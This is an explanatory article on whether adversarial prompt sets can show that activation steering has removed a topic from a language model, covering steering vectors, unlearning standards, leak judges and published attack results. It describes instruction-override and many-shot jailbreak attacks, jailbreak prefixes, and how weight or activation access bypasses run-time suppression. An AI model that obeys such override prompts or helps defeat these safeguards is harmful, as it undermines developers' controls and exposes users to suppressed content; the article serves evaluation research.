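# Can adversarial prompt sets show that steering has removed a topic from a language model?

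## What steering suppresses, and what it would mean for a topic to be removed

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Engineers have used steering to change a model's tone, the language it answers in and how readily it refuses requests. They also use it for suppression, which means trying to keep a chosen topic out of the output.

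A common way to check whether a topic stays suppressed is to use an adversarial prompt set, which contains prompts that people have written, or a program has searched for, to bring the topic back out. A response in which the topic appears is a leak, and the share of responses that leak is the leak rate. When the leak rate is close to zero, a developer may report that the topic is gone. Whether the test supports that report depends on what steering does inside the model and what "gone" means.

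### Activations and steering vectors

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Small open models have a few dozen layers, and the four used in Akar's *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) have between 26 and 36. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at any point is a running sum of everything the earlier layers contributed. Researchers call this sum the activation, the hidden state or the residual stream. Each layer starts from this sum, so a change an engineer makes at one layer carries forward to all later layers.

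Steering also depends on an assumption about how the model stores concepts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "this text is in German" corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and moving an activation along that direction strengthens the concept. In older word-vector systems, for example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", landed close to "queen". How far the hypothesis holds in large models is an open question. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rely only on a weaker version, in which roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work, and they concede that even this may not hold across all tasks, layers and models. If part of a topic lies outside the direction the engineer found, an operation on that direction will not affect that part.

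The simplest recipe for finding a direction is the difference of means. An engineer collects texts that show the concept and texts that do not, runs both groups through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives the formula for N positive texts y⁺ and M negative texts y⁻:

v = (1/N) Σ h(yᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σ h(yⱼ⁻)

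Here h(y) is the activation for text y, and v is the steering vector. That paper's experiments used 50 synthetic texts of each kind. Akar built an "answer in German" vector the same way, pairing German questions and answers with their English counterparts and reading the activations at the second-to-last token. The subtraction largely cancels what the paired texts share, such as subject and format, and leaves whatever differs consistently between them, including differences the engineer did not have in mind.

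Akar first tried Turkish but gave it up after finding that the model's knowledge of the language was too limited. A steering vector for a topic can only come from a model that already represents the topic, or at least something that separates texts about it from other texts. A working vector is therefore some evidence that the model contains knowledge of the topic.

Engineers can also train a vector. One method trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish positive from negative activations and uses its weights as the direction. Another adjusts the vector until the steered model writes the desired text. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled 72 instructions for each concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", and paired each instruction with an ordinary response and one that includes the concept. They trained vectors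 on these pairs with a standard language-modelling objective and with their own preference-based one, RePS. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes the difference of means as "optimization-free" because it requires only averaging, not training. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each activation using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers haven't settled which source of vectors is best. Akar cites one study that found mean differences better than the alternatives and another that found them weaker than earlier work had suggested.

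### Two ways to push a topic out

With a vector in hand, an engineer has two basic operations for suppression, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) sets side by side as activation addition and directional ablation. Addition moves the activation along the vector by a chosen factor α, and a negative factor moves it away from the topic:

h′ = h + αv, with α < 0

Projection first scales the vector to length one, v̂ = v/‖v‖, then measures how much of the activation lies along it and subtracts exactly that much:

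h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

A two-dimensional example shows how they differ. Suppose each activation had only two numbers and a developer wanted to suppress the topic of apple trees. Two texts about apple trees give the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), whose mean is (4, 5). Two texts about other things give (0, 1) and (2, 1), whose mean is (1, 1). The steering vector is v = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the unit direction is v̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

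The activation (5, 5) has a component of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 along the direction. Adding the vector with α = −1 gives (5, 5) − (3, 4) = (2, 1), which reduces the component to 2. Projecting the vector out gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the component to zero. The table also includes an ordinary text, and a text about cider-making that was not among the developer's examples.

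| Text | Activation | Component along v̂ | After adding −1 × v | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple trees | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (2, 1), component 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6), component 0 |
| Something else | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−3, −3), component −4.2 | (−0.48, 0.36), component 0 |
| Cider-making | (6, 0) | 3.6 | (3, −4), component −1.4 | (3.84, −2.88), component 0 |

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, even when the text has nothing to do with apple trees. It leaves some of the topic in the first text and moves the unrelated text to −4.2, well outside the range of the original texts. A larger factor would remove more of the topic but do more damage to unrelated text. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) reports the same trade-off in real models. Steering along sparse-autoencoder features with factors of −200, −300 and −400 produced progressively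 stronger forgetting on a set of cybersecurity questions, but larger factors also made the model less useful in general.

Projection needs no such factor, and it works perfectly on the developer's own examples. The apple-tree text at (5, 5) and the ordinary text at (2, 1) both land on (0.8, −0.6), so their projected activations are identical. The cider text also has a zero component along the direction, but it lands on (3.84, −2.88), far from where the ordinary texts land. Later layers still receive a signal that distinguishes this text, and they might use it to write about apples. The example is invented, and a real activation has thousands of numbers, so we can't infer from it how often this happens. It does show that a zero component along one direction doesn't guarantee that the topic is absent from the activation.

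It also matters where the engineer applies the operation, because every layer adds to the running sum and a later layer can put the topic's direction back. The version of directional ablation described in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) therefore applies the projection at all token positions and in all layers. Wu and colleagues used a one-sided variant that subtracts the component only when it is positive, so it doesn't change activations that already point away from the concept.

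### What steering leaves in place

Ostermann and colleagues compare three ways of adapting a trained model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations between input and output. One advantage they give for steering is that an engineer can apply, adjust or withdraw it immediately. This is a limitation when the aim is to remove a topic, because stopping the intervention restores the original model, including all its information on that topic.

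"Removed" can therefore describe, at most, the deployed system while the intervention is running, not the model file. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) point out in *CRISP* that anyone who has the parameters of an openly released model can bypass or reverse a run-time intervention, because the unwanted knowledge is still in those parameters. They had a reason to stress this weakness, since they were introducing a competing method that does change the weights. But this part of their case needs no experiment, because it follows from the fact that steering leaves the weights unchanged.

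The alternative to steering is usually called unlearning, in which developers change a model's weights so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the original, strict standard, called exact unlearning. The unlearning procedure must yield the same probability distribution of weights, over the randomness of training, as retraining without the data to be deleted. This is "not agreement on a finite prompt set". Approximate versions allow a bounded distance between the two distributions. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), exact unlearning is infeasible at the scale of large language models, and none of the approximate method families reviewed there produces a model equivalent to a retrained one. A claim that knowledge has been removed from the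 weights requires changing them, but Xu and colleagues warn that a change of parameters does not by itself establish success.

In practice, researchers use the word much more loosely. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ARIA, a system that never changes the model's weights. A small detector reads sparse-autoencoder features while the model writes. If the detector's score passes a threshold, the system answers "I don't know"; otherwise the unmodified model continues. This cut accuracy sharply on a set of hazardous cybersecurity questions, while a general exam score stayed within 1% of the original. Li and colleagues also call their approach runtime access control, which seems the more accurate name. Their theorem, too, is about access to the knowledge. It bounds the expected leakage by the rate at which the detector misses topic-related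 states, assuming that the intervention leaks nothing once it is triggered.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) concludes instead that run-time steering fails to achieve unlearning. Its experiments added a concept vector at run time, or projected it out, without updating any parameters. As the steering strength increased, scores on a truthfulness benchmark improved, but scores on hazardous questions and general knowledge either stayed the same or fell together. The evidence is too narrow for that conclusion, because a vector that changes truthfulness may have little to do with hazardous knowledge, and ARIA's figures show that selective suppression at run time is possible. The two papers differ more over what to call unlearning than over the experimental results.

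In *Position*, a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for deleting a precisely specified set of training data, with success measured against a model retrained without that data. They classify other methods called unlearning by their aim, such as lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling internal representations, overwriting facts or training the model to refuse. They place run-time interventions in a separate category, external filters, because these leave the model's weights unchanged.

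Yoon and colleagues mainly criticize the evidence used to show forgetting. Most evaluations count a model as having forgotten when it fails to give the reference answers to a set of questions, so a method that blocks answers will score well regardless of what knowledge remains in the model. Their example is TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. Its designers compared the unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later papers dropped the comparison and scored only the failure to answer. Yoon and colleagues also describe a model that learned mathematics from reasoning traces used without permission. Such a model could decline every question in the disputed dataset and still keep the skill it gained there.

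One reply to the paper is that in many deployments the whole risk is exposure, so a system that reliably withholds the topic does what its owner needs. Yoon and colleagues agree, and ask only that people call this non-disclosure. Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just to obtain a reference. Yoon and colleagues answer that the expense of meeting a standard does not change it, and that researchers can state which substitute they used. They are open to keeping "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, provided that each qualifier specifies what counts as evidence. This compromise seems the workable one, given how widely the loose usage has spread. Whichever term is used, showing that a steered model fails to output a topic is different from showing that what training put there is gone.

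### Three claims that a clean test might support

A developer who says that steering has dealt with apple trees could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the topic does not appear in responses to the tested prompts. It is supported by the number of prompts, responses and leaks. Counting leaks requires a rule for what counts as the topic, and choosing that rule takes some thought. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Similarly, the developer in the example has to decide whether a paragraph on cider is a leak.

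A stronger claim is that nobody with a stated level of access can elicit the topic. Elicitation is any attempt to make a system reveal content or ability that it does not show by default. The access level determines which parts of the system the person making the attempt may use or change. The claim covers every input available at that level, including those nobody has tried.

| Access level | What the tester may do | Position of the steering |
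|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Write inputs and read the responses | Always running |
| Sampling settings and partial responses | Also change how randomly the model picks words, draw many responses, or supply the opening of a response | Always running |
| Activations | Also read and alter the numbers inside the model as it runs | The tester can counteract it |
| Weights | Also retrain the model, or run it on other software | The tester can leave it out |

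A tester with access to activations can reverse steering by addition by adding v with the opposite factor, which restores the original activation. Projection destroys information in the activation it acts on, so nobody can tell from (0.8, −0.6) alone whether the removed component was 7 or 2. But the model computes the unprojected activation first, and the tester can read it before the projection is applied.

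Shankar and colleagues use a coarser scale from computer security. A black-box adversary has only prompts and outputs, a gray-box adversary also knows the model's family or the unlearning procedure, and a white-box adversary sees weights, gradients and activations. They match each class to a depth of forgetting. Suppressing behaviour works only against unsophisticated black-box adversaries, weakening the internal representation makes attacks harder for gray-box ones, and only true forgetting holds against white-box ones. The scale mixes what an adversary knows with what an adversary can do. For example, they list retraining on a small extra dataset under gray-box access, but retraining requires more than knowing which model it is. Listing what the tester can access avoids this confusion. They are still right that most published evaluations assume black-box conditions, and that a guarantee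 is only as strong as the class of adversary used in the test.

The strongest claim is removal, which means that the system behaves like a model that never learned the topic under every test the claim covers. The other two claims don't involve this comparison. A model that never learned about apple trees would still answer some questions about them correctly, by guessing or by reasoning from what it knows about pears. Yoon and colleagues note that a retrained model can still give partly correct answers, whereas a blanket refusal drives the measured overlap to zero and moves the system away from the reference. A leak rate of zero can therefore indicate both strong suppression and a poor match with a model that never learned the topic.

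A removal claim must also rule out the trivial solution, a system that answers nothing at all. Xu and colleagues build this into their test. For every path p by which the topic could reach the output, every access condition a and every observation time t, the remaining influence of the topic must stay below a limit set in advance:

V(p, a, t) ≤ ε(p)

At the same time, the system's retained abilities must stay above a floor, and unrelated changes in its behaviour must stay below a ceiling. Passing supports a claim of removal only for the paths, conditions and times that the testers covered, and a developer may not turn a failure into a pass by redrawing the boundary to exclude the part that failed. Xu and colleagues separate claims about a model from claims about a system, and run-time steering can support only claims about a system. The limit on time matters especially for steering, because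 a software update that drops the intervention brings the topic back without any retraining.

Experiments on very small networks show that a feature can remain recoverable after its output has almost disappeared. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies networks that signal whether features A and B are present in the input. Training can shrink the output for B to almost nothing while preserving the output for A, and the paper tests whether a small change would make the network recognise B again. In one family of these networks, restoring only the saved bias values brought detection of B back. A cruder repair, which took the absolute value of the suppressed score, gave wrong results on inputs without B, so a reappearing output does not always mean that the network has recovered the right feature. The networks are far simpler than a language model, and the paper does not present its results as certified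 removal of training data. For these networks, though, a test of outputs alone could not have shown whether B had been removed or only suppressed.

### From few leaks to "removed"

When developers run an adversarial prompt set on a steered model and find few or no leaks, they infer that the topic has been removed. This conclusion follows from the result only if four further premises are true, and reports of such tests may leave those premises unstated.

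1. The judge catches leaks. The judge is the model or rule that decides whether a response contains the topic, and the leak rate counts only what the judge flags. A response might describe grafting, blossom and an autumn harvest without ever using the word "apple".

2. The prompts cover the ways of asking, with enough independent tries. A topic can come up in a direct question, in another language, halfway through a recipe or as the answer to a crossword clue. Coverage is the extent to which the set represents that range. Independence matters as well, because two hundred rewordings of one question amount to fewer than two hundred separate tries, and because a model that picks its words partly at random may leak on the tenth response to a prompt after nine clean ones.

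3. Someone adapting to the suppression would do no better. In a fixed set, the prompts are chosen without regard to the suppression method under test. In adaptive elicitation, the tester watches how the steered system behaves and revises the next input accordingly. The premise is that the extra effort would turn up nothing that the fixed set missed.

4. No access beyond prompts matters to the claim. For a service that people reach only through a text box, the developer may mean exactly that and say so. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the claim would have to cover people who run it without the steering.

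If the judge is reliable, the count of flagged responses shows how often the tested prompts brought the topic out. If the prompts also have good coverage and the premise about adaptation holds, the result extends to prompts that nobody tried. The premise about access then lets the developer go from "no prompt brings the topic out" to "removed". For a steered system, "removed" can only mean that people limited to sending prompts will learn no more about apple trees from it than from a model that was never trained on text about them.

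## How the adversarial prompt set is built

Researchers who test steering usually start with a list of topics and a public collection of ordinary instructions, then have another language model rewrite the instructions so that they call for one of the topics. They may also add wording meant to overcome the suppression. They then decide how many responses to collect, how long each can be and how to score it. Any of these choices can lower the leak rate without making the suppression stronger, for example if researchers choose topics that are easy to suppress or cut the responses short.

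Wu and colleagues, who introduced the RePS method for training steering vectors, published their rewriting templates and rule-checking code with their results, so a reader can follow one prompt set from start to finish.

### Choosing topics and starting instructions

Most of the topics came from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that provides lists of 500 concepts. Its designers took the concepts from automatically generated labels for sparse-autoencoder features. A typical label is "terms related to online gambling and casinos". Wu and colleagues used these lists for Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For the Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, they used 100 concepts to save computing time.

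The concepts in AxBench are there because researchers had already found features for them inside a model. A developer who has to suppress a topic such as apple trees didn't choose it for that reason, and the model may represent it less neatly. Average AxBench scores could therefore somewhat overstate how well steering works on such topics.

For the attack tests, Wu and colleagues switched to 20 rules modelled on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions for which a program can check whether the model complied. The rules include answering only in Spanish, using only capital letters, adding at least four hashtags and giving several telephone numbers. Suppressing a rule means stopping the model from following it even when the user asks. None of the 20 is a subject like gambling or apple trees, so the attack results concern language, format and style. They may carry over to topics, but Wu and colleagues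 did not run the attacks on their AxBench topics.

The starting instructions came from AlpacaEval, a public set of general requests for testing chat assistants, with ten drawn at random for each concept. The response to a neutral request, such as how to wrap a present, would not normally mention apple trees, so if they appear after the rewriting, the added wording is the likely cause. The judge can also check whether the response answers the request, since a model with the topic suppressed should still explain how to wrap the present.

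The test instructions should not appear in the vector's training data, but they should not differ from that data in ways unrelated to the topic. AxBench took its training instructions for mathematical concepts from mathematics datasets, then tested on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues found clearly different steering scores for text, code and mathematics concepts, and suspected that this mismatch was the cause. For the Gemma-3 models, they drew new training instructions from the general text pool. Without that change, a low score might have been due to the unfamiliar kind of request rather than a weak vector.

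### Rewriting the instructions

A neutral instruction can't test suppression, because the topic would probably stay out of the response anyway. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each instruction and its concept to another language model, which rewrote the instruction to make the response include the concept. The template asked for a similar overall meaning and allowed the rewriter to add worked examples. For the apple-tree topic, an invented case might look like this:

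| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Starting instruction | How do I wrap a present neatly? |
| Rewritten instruction | How do I wrap a present neatly? Compare each step to caring for an apple tree. |
| What suppression should produce | Clear advice on wrapping, with no apple trees |

This method produces many prompts with little effort, and one template works for every concept. But the prompts are similar, since each is an open request for the concept. For the 20 rules, the rewriter's template included an instruction to make the demand "explicitly and directly". A set made this way therefore gives little evidence about indirect prompts, such as a question about cider or a crossword clue whose answer is "orchard".

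The rewriter can also fail by producing an instruction that would not bring up apple trees even in the unsteered model. In that case, a response that doesn't mention them is no evidence that the vector works. The developer can check for this by running the same prompts without any suppression and counting how many bring up the topic. Wu and colleagues' suppression tables compare vectors with written instructions but have no row for a model with no defence, so it's unclear how much of each score comes from the defence and how much from prompts that would have failed anyway.

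### Choosing the attacks

The rewritten instructions are already requests for what the developer wants to suppress. An attack adds something intended to defeat the defence. Wu and colleagues compared steering with a system prompt, which is text the developer uses to tell the model how to behave. For each concept, another model wrote a system prompt instructing the tested model to avoid that concept. The researchers placed this text either before the user's request ("prepended") or after it ("appended").

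One family of attacks exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions. The user's message asks for the forbidden feature and tells the model to disregard any instruction against it. If the model gives the user's message more weight than the developer's system prompt, that prompt loses its effect.

The other family, many-shot prompting, relies on the model's tendency to continue a pattern. The attacker fills the prompt with invented questions, each followed by an answer that breaks the developer's rule, and puts the real question at the end. If the rule forbids hashtags, every sample answer ends with several hashtags. Wu and colleagues used up to 200 such pairs, which another model generated from a template, and reported the results for the 12-billion-parameter model.

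Because the many-shot prompts were long, the researchers applied the vector only to the last 100 tokens of the prompt and to the response, leaving most of the sample answers unsteered. The results might not hold if steering covered the whole prompt.

### Collecting and scoring the responses

Before testing, the developer has to choose how strongly to steer the model. For ordinary suppression, Wu and colleagues followed AxBench and split the ten instructions for each concept into two groups of five. They tried 14 strengths, picked the one that scored best on one group, and reported its score on the other, so the strength wasn't graded on the same prompts used to choose it. This leaves only five graded instructions per concept, or 500 across the 100 concepts for the larger models, so the scores are limited evidence about prompts outside the set.

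The researchers generated each response by sampling words from the model's probabilities, and they used one random seed for all experiments. To check stability, they ran two settings three times each, and the highest steering scores differed by at most 0.05. That check covered adding concepts to responses, not suppressing them. It suggests that averages over many responses are fairly steady, but it doesn't show how often a suppressed topic would appear if someone sent the same prompt a hundred times.

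The Gemma-2 models could write at most 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words of English, and the Gemma-3 models could write up to 768. Wu and colleagues chose the longer limit because prompting worked best at that length, on average, when the aim was to add a concept. When the aim is to suppress one, a short limit can miss failures, because a response that avoids apple trees for its first hundred words may mention them in the next paragraph.

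The judge gives each response three scores from 0 to 2. The concept score c measures how strongly the concept appears, the instruction score i how well the response does what the user asked, and the fluency score f how well it reads. Because suppression aims for a low concept score, Wu and colleagues turn it around and use 2 − c, which is 2 when the concept is absent and 0 when it is fully present. They combine the three numbers with a harmonic mean:

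S = 3 / [1/(2 − c) + 1/i + 1/f]

If any of the three numbers is zero, the combined score is zero. Suppose the model gives good advice on wrapping a present and avoids apple trees but writes a little awkwardly, so that c = 0, i = 2 and f = 1. The three numbers are then 2, 2 and 1, and the score is 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If the model refuses, with c = 0, i = 0 and f = 2, the score is 0. An ordinary average of 2, 0 and 2 would give the refusal 1.33, even though it doesn't help the user.

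For AxBench topics, a language model gives all three scores. For the 20 rules, a program scores the concept and a language model gives the other two scores. The hashtag program, for example, gives 2 for four or more hashtags and proportionately less for fewer, while the Spanish program gives either 2 or 0. The combined score is useful for comparing methods, but it isn't a leak rate, because a score of 1 can come from leaks, poor writing or unhelpful answers.

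### Results with and without attacks

In ordinary tests of suppressing AxBench topics, system prompts scored higher than steering on every model. On Gemma-3 12B, the prepended prompt scored 1.297 and the RePS steering vector scored 1.035. On Gemma-3 27B, the prompt scored 1.258 and the vector 1.031. When users told the model to disregard the developer's instructions, the vector scored higher, with 0.870 to the prompt's 0.427 on 12B and 0.734 to 0.275 on 27B.

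The first comparison used 100 topics without an attack, and the second used the 20 rules with one, so the attack may not be the only reason prompting won the first and lost the second. For a direct comparison, an appendix to the paper gives scores for the same 20 rules without an attack.

| Gemma-3 model | Defence | AxBench topics, no attack | 20 rules, no attack | 20 rules, instruction attack | Fall on the 20 rules |
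|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | Prepended prompt | 1.297 | 0.769 | 0.427 | 44% |
| 12B | Appended prompt | – | 0.815 | 0.171 | 79% |
| 12B | RePS vector | 1.035 | 1.104 | 0.870 | 21% |
| 27B | Prepended prompt | 1.258 | 0.774 | 0.275 | 64% |
| 27B | Appended prompt | – | 0.815 | 0.135 | 83% |
| 27B | RePS vector | 1.031 | 0.960 | 0.734 | 24% |

On the 20 rules, the vector was already ahead of both kinds of system prompt before the attack. The reversal therefore comes at least partly from the switch to different concepts. The attack still mattered, since the prompts lost 44% to 83% of their scores and the vector lost only 21% to 24%. Wu and colleagues are right that the vector held up better on these models, but their main tables exaggerate the change in ranking. They attribute the prompts' poor results on larger models to those models' skill at following instructions, including instructions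 to ignore the developer.

They also write that steering was more robust across all four models, but this depends on the layer. On Gemma-2 9B, a RePS vector at layer 20 scored 0.952 under attack, well above the prepended prompt's 0.561. At layer 31, the same method scored 0.518, slightly below the prompt. A developer who tested only layer 20 would not learn how easily a poor choice of layer can remove the advantage.

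On the 12B model, suppression worked well for rules against emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language, but less well for rules against passive sentences, the past tense and blank lines between paragraphs. Wu and colleagues suggest that features which rarely appear in the model's normal writing provide a clearer training signal. Avoiding the past tense is also harder than avoiding emojis, because many ordinary answers need the past tense.

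One of their sample responses shows how narrow a rule can be. The user asked for instructions for wrapping a present, written only in capital letters. The steered model wrote that it would use all capitals, then gave the instructions in normal type. Steering had suppressed the format but not the mention of capital letters, so a developer who wanted to keep the subject out would have to count the response as a leak.

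The defences were more closely matched against many-shot prompts. As the number of sample answers grew, the vector did much better than a prepended prompt but only about as well as an appended one. However, models under many-shot attack often repeated parts of the appended prompt to the user before answering, which the score doesn't capture. A developer who wants to keep those instructions private might prefer the vector even if both defences score the same.

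### Attacks designed for a different defence

Both attack families target system prompts. Telling a model to ignore its instructions works if the defence is an instruction, and many-shot examples work against an instruction by showing the model a long run of answers that break it. Steering changes the activations directly rather than through text, whatever the user writes. The attacks can still make suppression harder, for instance by demanding hashtags more forcefully, but they aren't designed to find weaknesses in the steering vector.

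Wu and colleagues describe no prompts tuned against the vector in their appendices. The templates give the rewriting model a rule and an instruction, but no responses from the steered system. The researchers cite earlier work on finding attacks through repeated queries but describe no such search of their own. They also chose the vector's strength for the instruction attack using unattacked prompts, so they didn't tune the strength to the attack either.

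Such a test can help a developer choose between a system prompt and a steering vector for a public chatbot. Users may not know that the chatbot uses steering, and many would try familiar tricks for getting around system prompts, so it is useful to see which method withstands them. The result is weaker evidence about a person who studies the steered chatbot and changes the request after each failure, and a claim that steering has removed a topic must hold for that person too.

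### Other tests of robustness

Several other studies report adversarial tests of steering, but they use the word "robustness" for different things. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* tests the opposite of suppression. It introduces PrOSV, a steering vector that makes a model include a concept by changing activations at only a few prompt tokens. In its adversarial test, another model rewrites AlpacaEval instructions to forbid the concept, and the steering succeeds if the response includes it anyway.

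Across 50 concepts, prompting was least resistant to these attacks, and full-strength vectors applied to the entire prompt and response were most resistant. Those vectors also damaged the model most, cutting accuracy on a small set of arithmetic problems by 68 to 90 percentage points, compared with 18 to 29 for PrOSV. The paper concludes that PrOSV better balances resisting attacks with preserving the model's abilities. That helps an engineer who wants apple trees in every response, but it doesn't show that a negative version of the same vector would keep them out.

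In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested whether small changes to a question could stop steering from working. They steered five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters towards traits such as conscientiousness, using yes-or-no questions. Three existing programs altered the questions by swapping in synonyms, changing characters or replacing words with a language model's suggestions. The programs searched for a version that lowered the steered model's probability of giving the target answer, within a limit on how much the meaning could change.

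Le and Le call steering directionally robust on a question if it still pushes the model towards the target answer after the question's wording changes. They measured the push against the unsteered model on the same altered question, which matters because the new wording may confuse the model even without steering. The share of questions on which steering was directionally robust fell by as much as 64%.

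Their results on answer probabilities are harder to interpret. In one test on the 30-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the conscientious answer was 0.94 both without steering and with one of the steering methods. After the attack, the steered model's probability fell to 0.14. Since steering had added almost nothing, much of that fall probably came from the model's sensitivity to wording. Suppression tests can mislead in the opposite direction, because steering can appear to work on prompts where the unsteered model would never have raised the topic.

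Chat models sometimes refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as one for a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering can reduce these refusals, and in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested whether it also weakens refusals of harmful requests. They tried five steering methods on four models, using versions of the methods designed to keep the models refusing harmful requests. They then sent the models harmful requests from a benchmark, first plainly and then with existing jailbreak text in front, and used a classifier to score how safe the responses were.

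On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the unsteered safety score was 0.97 for plain requests and 0.55 for requests with the jailbreak text. Difference-of-means steering lowered the plain score by 0.04 and the jailbreak score by 0.28. Across all 20 combinations of method and model, steering changed the plain score by between −0.10 and +0.05 and lowered the jailbreak score by 0.05 to 0.30. Testing only plain requests would have made steering look almost harmless. The unsteered baseline is just as important, because without it a reader would attribute to steering the drop that the jailbreak text causes by itself.

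### Suppression in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports something closer to a leak rate. The company sampled prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset, in categories such as weapons and manipulation. It then measured the attack success rate, which is the term for the leak rate when the content is harmful. Its intervention lowered that rate from 80% to 29% on Steerling-8B, the company's own 8-billion-parameter model.

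Steerling-8B learns directions for 33,732 labelled concepts during training and uses them to compute its output, whereas engineers usually have to find a topic's direction after a model is trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a suppression method for Steerling-8B. The method steers by addition with a negative factor and also changes the logits, the scores the model gives to every token in its vocabulary before choosing one.

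For each token v, the second part calculates a number a(v) that says how much the concept's direction raises that token's logit. Simply subtracting a(v) would lower the logits of related words, but it would also raise the logit of any word with a negative a(v). When Madsen and colleagues tried this on a concept about academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" gained. They therefore use a gate that subtracts only positive values:

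new logit = old logit − s × max(0, a(v))

Here s is the strength of the suppression. An invented example for apple trees, with s = 1, shows the effect:

| Token | Old logit | a(v) | After simple subtraction | After gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orchard | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| paper | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| engine | 3 | −3 | 6 | 3 |

Simple subtraction wrongly makes "engine" the most likely word, whereas the gate does not adjust "engine", so "paper" is the most likely. But the gate acts on individual tokens, so a response could still describe grafting and blossom in words whose a(v) is low. Only the change to the activations could suppress such a response. A prompt set for this system should therefore include requests that invite paraphrase as well as requests that name the topic.

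Madsen and colleagues explain suppression but don't score how well it works. Their appendix describes a language-model judge for steering that rates the concept and the quality of the text separately, each from 0 to 2. Researchers could use such a judge for suppression by reversing the concept score, as Wu and colleagues did. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) reports a test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, but it measured only adding concepts. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered text quality from 1.633 to 1.371. For suppression, Nguyen shows a single prompt, about a landlord who has kept a tenant's deposit.

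The fall from 80% to 29% doesn't fill this gap, because Guide Labs not only suppressed the topic but also copied into the model the pattern of concept activity that goes with the reply "I cannot help with that". Some of the improvement may come from pushing the model towards refusal, and the published figure doesn't separate the two effects. Guide Labs calls the work an initial evaluation, and its announcement doesn't include the number of prompts or say who or what judged the responses.

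The company also says that its method did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. That comparison used a different model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, and did not include the Llama's success rate before fine-tuning, so it can't show which method produced the larger improvement. Nearly three in ten of the sampled prompts still drew a harmful response, so suppression did not even keep the content out of the responses tested.

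## How a response is counted as a leak

Before counting leaks, the developer has to define what it means for the topic to appear. A response can name the topic, describe it without naming it, or give enough information for a reader to infer it. Suppose the developer has suppressed the topic of apple trees and a user asks what to plant in a small garden. The table classifies four invented responses.

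| Response | Names apple trees | Describes them | Lets a reader infer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't talk about apple trees, but I can suggest some herbs." | Yes | No | Not needed |
| "Plant a grafted sapling in winter. It has pink and white blossom in spring and crisp red or green fruit in autumn." | No | Yes | Probably |
| "Choose the tree whose fruit goes into cider." | No | Barely | Yes |
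| "Lavender does well in a small sunny bed." | No | No | No |

A search for the word "apple" flags only the refusal, which contains no information about growing apple trees. It misses the planting advice, which a model that never learned about apple trees would be unlikely to give. The search could be enough for a company that only wants to keep a name off its website, but not for a developer who claims to have removed the topic. The refusal is also evidence against removal, because the user never mentioned apple trees and the system must therefore still have some way of representing them. If the user had named them, the model might just have repeated the words.

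For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues told their judge to score by meaning, because a response can express a concept without using its label. Their scale runs from 0 to 2, so the developer still has to decide whether a 1, which the cider clue might get, counts as a leak. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the cutoff can matter for harmful content. One of the paper's judges rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting every rating of 3 or more gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

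People also disagree about whether a paraphrase counts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) steers models towards single words such as "airport" or "belief", and three graduate students labelled 200 of the steered texts. The judge agreed with the students least on abstract words, where some labels depended on whether to accept a paraphrase. The students also disagreed most with one another on these words. Overall, the judge found 79% of the texts in which most of the students saw the target. A judge with the same detection rate would miss about a fifth of the leaks in a suppression test.

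### How often judges are wrong

Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and counted 48 (4.6%) as harmful. A developer would hope for a similarly low rate after suppression. The table gives the results for five of the judges.

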